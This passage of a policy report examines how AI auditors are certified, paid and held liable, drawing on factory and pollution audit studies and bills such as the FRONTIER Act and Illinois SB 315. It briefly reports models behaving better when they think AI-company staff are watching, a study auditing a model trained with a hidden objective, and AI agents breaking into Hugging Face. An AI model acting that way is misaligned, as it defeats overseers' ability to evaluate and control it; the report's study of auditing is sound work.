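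When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether a candidate can assess risks and explain its methods, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

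No company has to use an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Companies might still want an IVO's audit because, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

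Under an earlier version, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A lax certifier could have protected careless developers. This version would have written into law the kind of deference to paperwork that Lauren Edelman found in the courts. Dropping the presumption makes the final law safer for injured people but gives companies less reason to seek an assessment.

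Virginia is studying whether to license auditing bodies, and some have proposed federal licensing. The British government is starting with individual professionals. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it plans a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later become the basis for certifying or registering them.

### What factory audits suggest about training

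There seems to be no study of whether certified AI auditors find more problems than uncertified ones. The nearest evidence comes from audits of factory working conditions, which can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a labour standard that forbids such conditions.

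Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They counted the violations in each report, such as child labour, unpaid wages or blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5. They then estimated how the number of violations varied with the make-up of the audit team.

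| Feature of the audit team | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more in-house training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| All women, compared with all men | 0.35 more |
| Women and men, compared with all men | nearly 0.5 more |
| Includes someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Includes someone with a graduate degree | no clear difference |
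| More members trained in a certification scheme such as SA8000 | no clear difference |

A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught practical skills, such as detecting a falsified payroll. More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

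These results favour practical training over general education, but the evidence on degrees is limited because nearly every auditor had a bachelor's degree and 87% of the teams had nobody with a master's. The certification-scheme training taught auditors the rules for certifying a factory, which is different from earning a professional certificate, so its result doesn't show that credentials like ISACA's are useless.

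Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, which rules out the explanation that the best-trained auditors went to the worst factories. Managers also told the researchers that they assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. But the researchers could count only the violations that auditors reported, and a team that reports more may be more observant or merely fussier. Auditors also have to look for different things in factories and AI companies, and a locked fire exit is much easier to recognise than a model that behaves well only during tests.

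The finding about returning auditors is a reason to rotate staff, since people who have visited before may look where they looked last time or come to like the managers. The benefit of mixed-gender teams may come partly from interviews, since auditors told the researchers that female factory workers spoke more openly to women. Staff at an AI company may also tell one auditor things they would keep from another, so an audit firm should consider more than technical skill when choosing a team.

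A later working paper, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), examined whether factories improved after their audits. Factories with highly trained auditors were more likely to improve, especially if the companies buying their goods took a cooperative approach. For factories already under outside pressure to comply, the auditors' training made no measurable difference. One explanation is that well-trained auditors teach managers how to fix problems. That is useful, but an auditor who designs a repair one year may have to judge it the next. Under AB 1405, auditors are to describe suitable remedies but may not evaluate their own work, so California will have to decide how detailed their advice can be.

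### What auditors themselves wanted

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in and around the field and asked them to rank 13 possible regulations. They ranked a law requiring audits highest and accreditation of auditors near the bottom, with 75 people putting accreditation last. The survey is from 2022, only 56 respondents had worked on an audit, and almost all of them were in the United States or Europe. Some may also have feared that accreditation would exclude them.

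But their other answers suggest that a lack of credentials was not their biggest obstacle. Among auditors who described their unmet needs, 65% said that clients would not commit to fixing the problems an audit found, a difficulty that better-trained auditors would still face.

The survey gives some support to the case for training and shared methods. Only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked the accuracy or fairness of a system, while about half looked at the company's engineering process and only 24% at its protection for whistleblowers. An auditor used to checking accuracy or fairness would need new skills for a company-wide audit, such as interviewing staff and tracing a decision through the records.

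When respondents named the best auditors, everyone who got more than one mention had published at least one audit. Publication lets outsiders judge the quality of the work directly, which a certificate does not. But only four of 43 auditors asked to share their methods provided a link to any results. Confidentiality agreements with clients prevented many from doing so. Without published work, clients and regulators have to rely more on credentials.

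### Who could be shut out, and who could take over

The survey recommended formal evaluation of auditors and perhaps accreditation, but warned against excluding independent researchers, journalists and community groups. A small charity, for example, may be unable to afford exam fees, insurance and an accreditation visit.

How much a licensing rule could restrict researchers and journalists depends on which activities it covers. AB 1405 restricts audits of internal controls needed for compliance with state law, so it should not cover a reporter who tests a public chatbot or analyses court records. However, the bill doesn't explicitly exempt research or journalism, and an early regulation confirming that such work is not covered would help. SB 813 lets universities and non-profits become IVOs. The EU's Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" request data from large platforms for a particular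 study without becoming auditors, but most reporters are ineligible because applicants must belong to a research organisation.

Terzis and colleagues worry more about who will dominate the profession. In 2017 the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audited 497 of the S&P 500 companies. These firms have long benefited from audit laws. Founders of two of them helped write an 1868 British railway law that required a form of accounting their firms specialised in, and then became major auditors of railways. But the firms have resisted laws that would specify how they must audit.

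The researchers saw the same thing starting to happen with online platforms. When the EU finalised its rules on platform audits, it added a sentence stating that a firm may audit a platform even if it also audits the company's accounts. Large firms can also subcontract the technical work to small specialists. The specialist then depends on the large firm for future contracts, and the large firm decides how much of an unwelcome finding to include in the report. Terzis and colleagues expect routine, repeatable checks to displace the more inventive methods that researchers use.

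They have been partly right, since accounting firms have audited some of the largest platforms, but not all of them. California's special treatment of accountants will probably help the large firms, because they can keep using their existing procedures. There is a case for allowing these firms to audit algorithms, since they have thousands of trained staff, disciplinary bodies and long experience of obtaining records from reluctant clients. They may lack people who can examine a model, but requiring each audit team to prove its technical competence would address that more directly than a rule about its members' profession.

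### The industry's case against SB 813

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, the hiring-software company Workday and the accounting firm EY, wrote to McNerney in August to oppose SB 813. It argued that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. The state could end up favouring methods that turn out to be poor. But it takes years to train auditors and set up a system for approving them. New York required audits without any check on who could perform them, and some auditors then invented the test data.

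The letter also criticized SB 813 for requiring no minimum experience, record of successful work, accreditation or independent validation of methods. This is correct, because the law only lists things for the agency to "consider". But the criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods are too immature to choose between, since a method is hard to validate before people agree on what counts as a good result. The Business Software Alliance would rely on international standards and accreditation instead. The main accreditation standard available, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification of management systems, so accreditation under it would not yet show that a firm can assess a model's risks.

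The alliance's other main objection is that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. If an audit counts in a company's favour in a lawsuit, a jury might hold the lack of one against a rival. SB 813 says that failing to follow a standard does not create liability by itself, but it doesn't stop a lawyer from mentioning that a company had no audit. Whether this pressure to get audited is a defect depends on whether one wants more companies to have audits. The alliance prefers risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves.

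### Too few auditors, and too little to teach them

Tighter entry rules could also leave too few auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A company that trains its own models would need auditors who understand training data, security and safeguard design, among other things. AI developers want the same people and can usually pay them more. By Chiodo's standard, no one auditor's certificate could be enough, so AB 1405 sensibly applies its requirement to the skills of the whole team.

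Nobody yet knows some of the answers that an exam for auditors would have to test. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that leading models respond differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. An auditor might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't "really know how to solve" this problem. Instructors can warn auditors about it but cannot yet teach them a reliable remedy, and much of what auditors learn may be out of date before a three-year certificate expires.

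Practical tests could help certify auditors, because an examiner can check whether they find a fault without telling them how to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model.

An accreditation body could do something similar with ten planted faults and a pass mark of eight. A firm with a 50% chance of finding each fault would pass about 5% of the time, while a firm with a 90% chance would pass 93% of the time. The examiners would also have to count false alarms, or a firm could pass by reporting everything as a fault. They could plant only faults they already understood, so they would need to add new ones after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which few auditors would have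 thought to test for.

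## How auditors are chosen, paid and held liable

In most audit markets, the auditee picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Even an auditor who finds every fault planted in an exam may therefore leave a real one out of a report to avoid losing the client.

### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from auditing a developer, and this year finds a serious fault. If the auditor reports it, the developer pays this year's fee and hires another firm next year. If the auditor leaves it out, this year's profit is the same, but the developer stays for five more years and brings in another $500,000. The risk is that someone discovers the omission. The auditor would then lose this client, along with $1.5 million in damages and lost business elsewhere. If *p* is the chance of discovery:

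*expected gain from leaving the fault out = (1 − p) × $500,000 − p × $1,500,000*

An auditor who keeps quiet gains $400,000 on average if the chance of discovery is 5%, but loses $300,000 on average if it is 40%. The break-even chance is 25%, which is the future profit from the client ($500,000) divided by $2 million, the sum of that profit and the loss on discovery.

Real markets are less stark, because a developer may keep an honest auditor and some customers will pay more for a report that others believe. An auditor can also go easy on a client without making this calculation. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they want to.

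### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm picks and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed certification, had to leave a plant after three years, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

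The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
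3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would re-check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

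Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors had not been warned that re-checks were possible. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

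The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

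About six months after the last audit visits, the plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

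Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They expect the parts to depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win business. They also warn that re-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

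Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules also assign environmental auditors at random, as LiveLaw's *Green Audits* explains. But Mongabay India points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

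### Which parts of the reform suit AI

Two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same kind of instrument can expect fairly similar readings. Some AI findings are almost as easy to re-check. A second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from an employer's records, or rerun 3,000 test questions on a stored copy of a model. The Gujarat design would suit New York City's hiring audits particularly well, because they cover many employers and use one formula. A re-checker who asked for the original records would soon have found the auditors who made up applicants' scores.

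Auditors can't take a reading that shows whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, so if a second team re-checks an audit and reaches a different conclusion, either team could be right. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage auditors to write whatever they expect other auditors to write. Paying auditors for each fault they find would encourage false alarms.

A regulator could still re-check the work behind the judgement, for example by confirming that the auditor drew the sample at random and interviewed the people listed in the report. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012), in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could work with a few people at an AI developer to remove some entries from the auditor's copy of the incident log. Unlike an exam, this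 would test auditors while they had a client to please.

Random assignment would be harder for developers of the most capable models, because there are few such developers and few teams able to examine their models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. A random draw offers much less protection when there are only two or three candidates and one has friends at the company. A new team would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complicated settings such as financial auditing.

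### Financial auditing after Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. If the auditor in the earlier example also made $300,000 a year from consulting for the developer, the relationship would be worth $2 million over five years instead of $500,000. Honesty would then be more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeded 57%, rather than 25%.

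Andersen had a great deal to lose, but its staff still shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Staff may have taken this risk partly because a firm's interests can differ from those of the partners who run an account. A partner whose income and standing depend on one large client may take a risk that would be foolish for the firm.

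The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the public companies they audit. A committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its managers, must hire and oversee the auditor. The lead partner must hand over the account after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea. If the auditor in the example had to leave after two more years, the future profit would fall to $200,000 and the break-even chance of discovery to about 12%. But Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at a plant and still got false reports, so a shorter relationship does little if almost nobody checks the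 work.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do that checking. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the files and report any in which the auditor had too little evidence to support the opinion. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, as they did before the act, though now through the committee of directors.

### How often inspectors find deficient audits

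More than two decades later, inspectors still find many deficient audits. Across all the firms they inspected, the share of audits with deficiencies rose from 29% in 2020 to 40% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). The PCAOB reported 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. Eight American firms that it inspects annually, all outside the global networks, had a rate of 52% in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

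The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, do better. Their combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, 26% in 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 8%, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% (Flook 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). A PCAOB staff report in October 2026 found that audits had also improved at a broad range of other firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

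The Big Four's PCAOB inspection results improved sharply from 2024 to 2025, which may mean that the auditors became much more careful or that the inspections changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) put the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over three rounds of inspections. The 2025 results appeared under a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program", according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Elsewhere, the share of inspected audits with at least one problem has risen since 2022, according to a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

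A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the audit profession's own organisation, the Center for Audit Quality, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. But an auditor who collected too little evidence may have missed an error that nobody has found yet. The guide also stresses that inspectors concentrate on risky areas, so their samples may not represent a firm's work as a whole.

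No inspectorate publishes such figures for AI auditing. If established firms with exams, licences and regular inspections sometimes have a rate of one in four, AI auditors without any of these are unlikely to do better.

### Other ways to choose and pay AI auditors

Under the main American proposals of 2026, AI developers would still hire their own auditors. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a related bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require an annual compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, adequacy assessments by an IVO at least every six months. A developer could not tie the compliance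 auditor's fee to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer could still replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly has a similar condition. An organisation that gets most of its income from a few AI companies will find it difficult to show this. The FRONTIER Act has two better safeguards. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The government could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't set a frequency.

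Having a regulator assign the auditor would go further, because the auditee could no longer reward leniency with repeat business. This would remove the $500,000 from the payoff example, so any real chance of discovery would be enough to make honesty the better choice. But the auditor would then want to please the regulator, which may prefer to avoid a scandal. The regulator would also need to know which teams can examine which kinds of system.

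Under pooled funding, developers would pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to what they spend on computing. The fund could set a fee high enough to pay for proper audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* already mentions a similar charge, with fees from large developers helping to fund the agency that licenses IVOs. But pooled funding works poorly unless auditors are assigned, because developers could otherwise choose the most lenient one. An auditor that refuses a fee may also still depend on developers. METR, for example, accepted OpenAI's credits and still worried about whether companies would invite outsiders back.

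An insurer that covers a developer's losses has its own reason to want an accurate audit. Research on credit ratings offers some indirect support for having those who bear the risk hire the auditor. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

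However, an insurer mainly cares about losses it might have to pay. If a policy covers up to $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $200 million accident as in a $20 billion one. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which argues for strict liability for developers, describes failures too large for any insurer to absorb. At the other extreme, job applicants who never learn that software rejected them will not make a claim. Insurance therefore suits harms that victims can recognize and that happen often enough for insurers to price.

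Public auditors have no clients to lose, but they may lack money, staff or independence from politicians. Gujarat's High Court had introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. With that budget, public employees could perhaps audit the few largest developers themselves. For thousands of employers using hiring tools, it would be more practical for private auditors to do most of the audits and public auditors to repeat a random sample of them.

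Desai proposes a more modest remedy. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, meet minimum qualifications and submit their work to independent review. Several AI companies agreed in September 2026 to a White House accord that calls for outside assessments, but she objects that it doesn't define who may carry them out or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her rules are sensible, though they would favour her own assurance firm, and independent review could raise the chance of discovering a bad audit. However, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and California's ban on auditing one's own work doesn't change that either.

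### Whether verifiers should be immune from lawsuits

Liability could keep auditors honest by making bad audits more expensive for them. The Great American AI Act draft would instead make IVOs immune from claims over losses from models they had audited. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the audit requirements would expire after three years and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The government would therefore depend heavily on auditors who could not be sued by people harmed by a bad audit.

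The FRONTIER Act sets out a similar shield in detail. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". A company that lost $2 billion in property could not sue at all. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in health emergencies, and even a reckless assessment might not meet it. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case. The shield covers only IVOs, so a firm without a licence could still face a lawsuit over its annual compliance audit.

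These proposals protect the verifier but still let people sue the developer. The early version of California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers instead, and its backer, the advocacy group Fathom, expected similar bills in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Protecting certified developers tempts them to seek out a lenient verifier, whereas a verifier that is itself protected has less reason to be careful.

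The case for shielding auditors from liability begins with how far a claim could exceed their fee. A small group of specialists might earn $1 million from an assessment and then face a $1 billion claim. They may be unable to buy insurance, and the most capable could decide to do other work. Those who remained might fill their reports with so many warnings that readers could not tell which ones mattered. Juries would also judge auditors' work with hindsight, and courts would have little to compare it with, because the profession has not agreed what competent work looks like. The developer, which built the model and profited from it, would usually have much more money to compensate victims.

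The argument against shielding auditors from lawsuits follows from the payoff example. If damages make up $1 million of the $1.5 million the auditor loses on discovery, immunity cuts the loss to $500,000. The break-even chance of discovery then rises from 25% to 50%, so leniency is profitable in many more cases. Lawsuits can also make discovery more likely, because a victim's lawyer has a reason to read the audit files line by line, whereas an understaffed regulator may never open them. If the developer goes bankrupt after a disaster, its auditor may be the only defendant left with any money.

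Liability has a mixed record too. Andersen faced lawsuits and lost its business, but the risk of this had not kept its audits of Enron honest. Very large claims also add less deterrence than they seem to, because a firm with $20 million in assets and insurance can lose only $20 million, whether the court awards $50 million or $5 billion.

This suggests capping damages rather than abolishing them. A law could require IVOs to carry insurance and make them liable for negligence up to, say, ten times their fee. A specialist firm could probably insure against a $10 million claim and would still have a good reason to inspect the logs. Once a demanding standard of practice exists, courts could count compliance with it in the IVO's favour.

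The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of losing a licence instead. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This threat could deter a firm that does nothing else as much as a lawsuit would. But it works only if officials look for bad assessments before a catastrophe exposes one, so a law that gives IVOs immunity should at least require regular, random re-checks of their work.

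## What happens after an audit: publication, enforcement and remedy

An auditor's finding changes an organisation only if someone with power over the organisation receives it and acts. The hypothetical lender's model recommended loans for 2,100 of the 5,000 women who applied, but only 1,800 women got one, so loan officers must have refused at least 300 women whom the model recommended. If an auditor reports this, a regulator could order the lender to change how its officers review files. That correction would help future applicants but not those 300 women, who need a remedy such as a fresh decision or compensation. If the lender can't fix the process quickly, someone may also have to stop it from using the process until it does. A law can provide for correction, remedy or suspension without providing for the other two.

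### Three American arrangements of 2026

Illinois's SB 315, officially the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress, and the White House accord is a set of voluntary promises by six companies.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
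| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the act | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework; for the largest developers, also adequacy | Not specified |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | The developer; the government gets adequacy reports at the same time | Not specified |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | Not specified |
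| What an adverse finding triggers | Publication, then possibly a lawsuit by the state Attorney General | Possible daily penalties for breaking the framework; a response plan if safeguards are inadequate; referral within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent | Nothing specified |
| Who can stop a model | No stated power | The Secretary of Commerce | The company |
| New right for injured people to sue the developer | None | None | None |

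### Illinois: publish the finding and wait for the Attorney General

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in early July. The act applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, explains any serious departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

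Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes what Illinois requires after an audit. Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

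Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document and failing to report a serious incident as examples of what can draw a penalty. It does not include a bad audit result among them. But the act also requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an auditor who finds that a company skipped a promised test has probably found a violation. The Attorney General would then have to decide whether to sue, starting from a copy of the audit report that the developer had redacted. Neither law firm describes any power to suspend a model.

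The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than a thorough audit would have cost. The developer may worry more about bad publicity, especially if it sells to banks or governments.

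Illinois requires a compliance audit, so the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The act's separate rules on incidents only partly make up for this. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but according to Latham & Watkins, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another category, for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

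### The FRONTIER Act: an opinion on adequacy, and a power to stop

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is dated 23 July 2026 and has five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

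The bill has not become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but what they will do about AI is "as yet unclear" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

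The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American plan for what should happen after an AI audit. Its annual compliance audit would cover developers that had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks. If an auditor found that one had not, the U.S. Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted, along with a court order to comply. State attorneys general who had opted into the system could do the same. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

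Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack. The IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a disaster.

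If the IVO found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer would have to publish a redacted version and send the IVO's opinion on its plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If later information undermined a favourable conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

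The bill is weakest at the next step. It lists penalties for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a reporting deadline, but none for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer could face daily penalties for breaking a minor promise in its own framework. But until officials write regulations defining the circumstances "mandating corrective action", a developer could apparently answer every letter on time, keep safeguards that the IVO had called inadequate, and face no penalty.

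A finding of imminent catastrophe would require the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use, without advance notice if there was no time to give it. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs.

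A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while the provisional order is in force. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

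The referral would not oblige the Secretary to act. The bill makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. So if the Secretary ignored a referral, no other official could restrict the model on that ground.

A serious finding could fit neither procedure well. METR's October review of Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, but not mainly because of the safeguards. An IVO that reached the same conclusion would have no imminent danger to refer and could only recommend improvements.

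The bill would probably also prevent the Illinois audits from starting. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 as a target of this clause, along with the California and New York laws. States could still regulate users of AI, so New York City's rules for employers should survive.

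### The White House accord: auditors without a stated task

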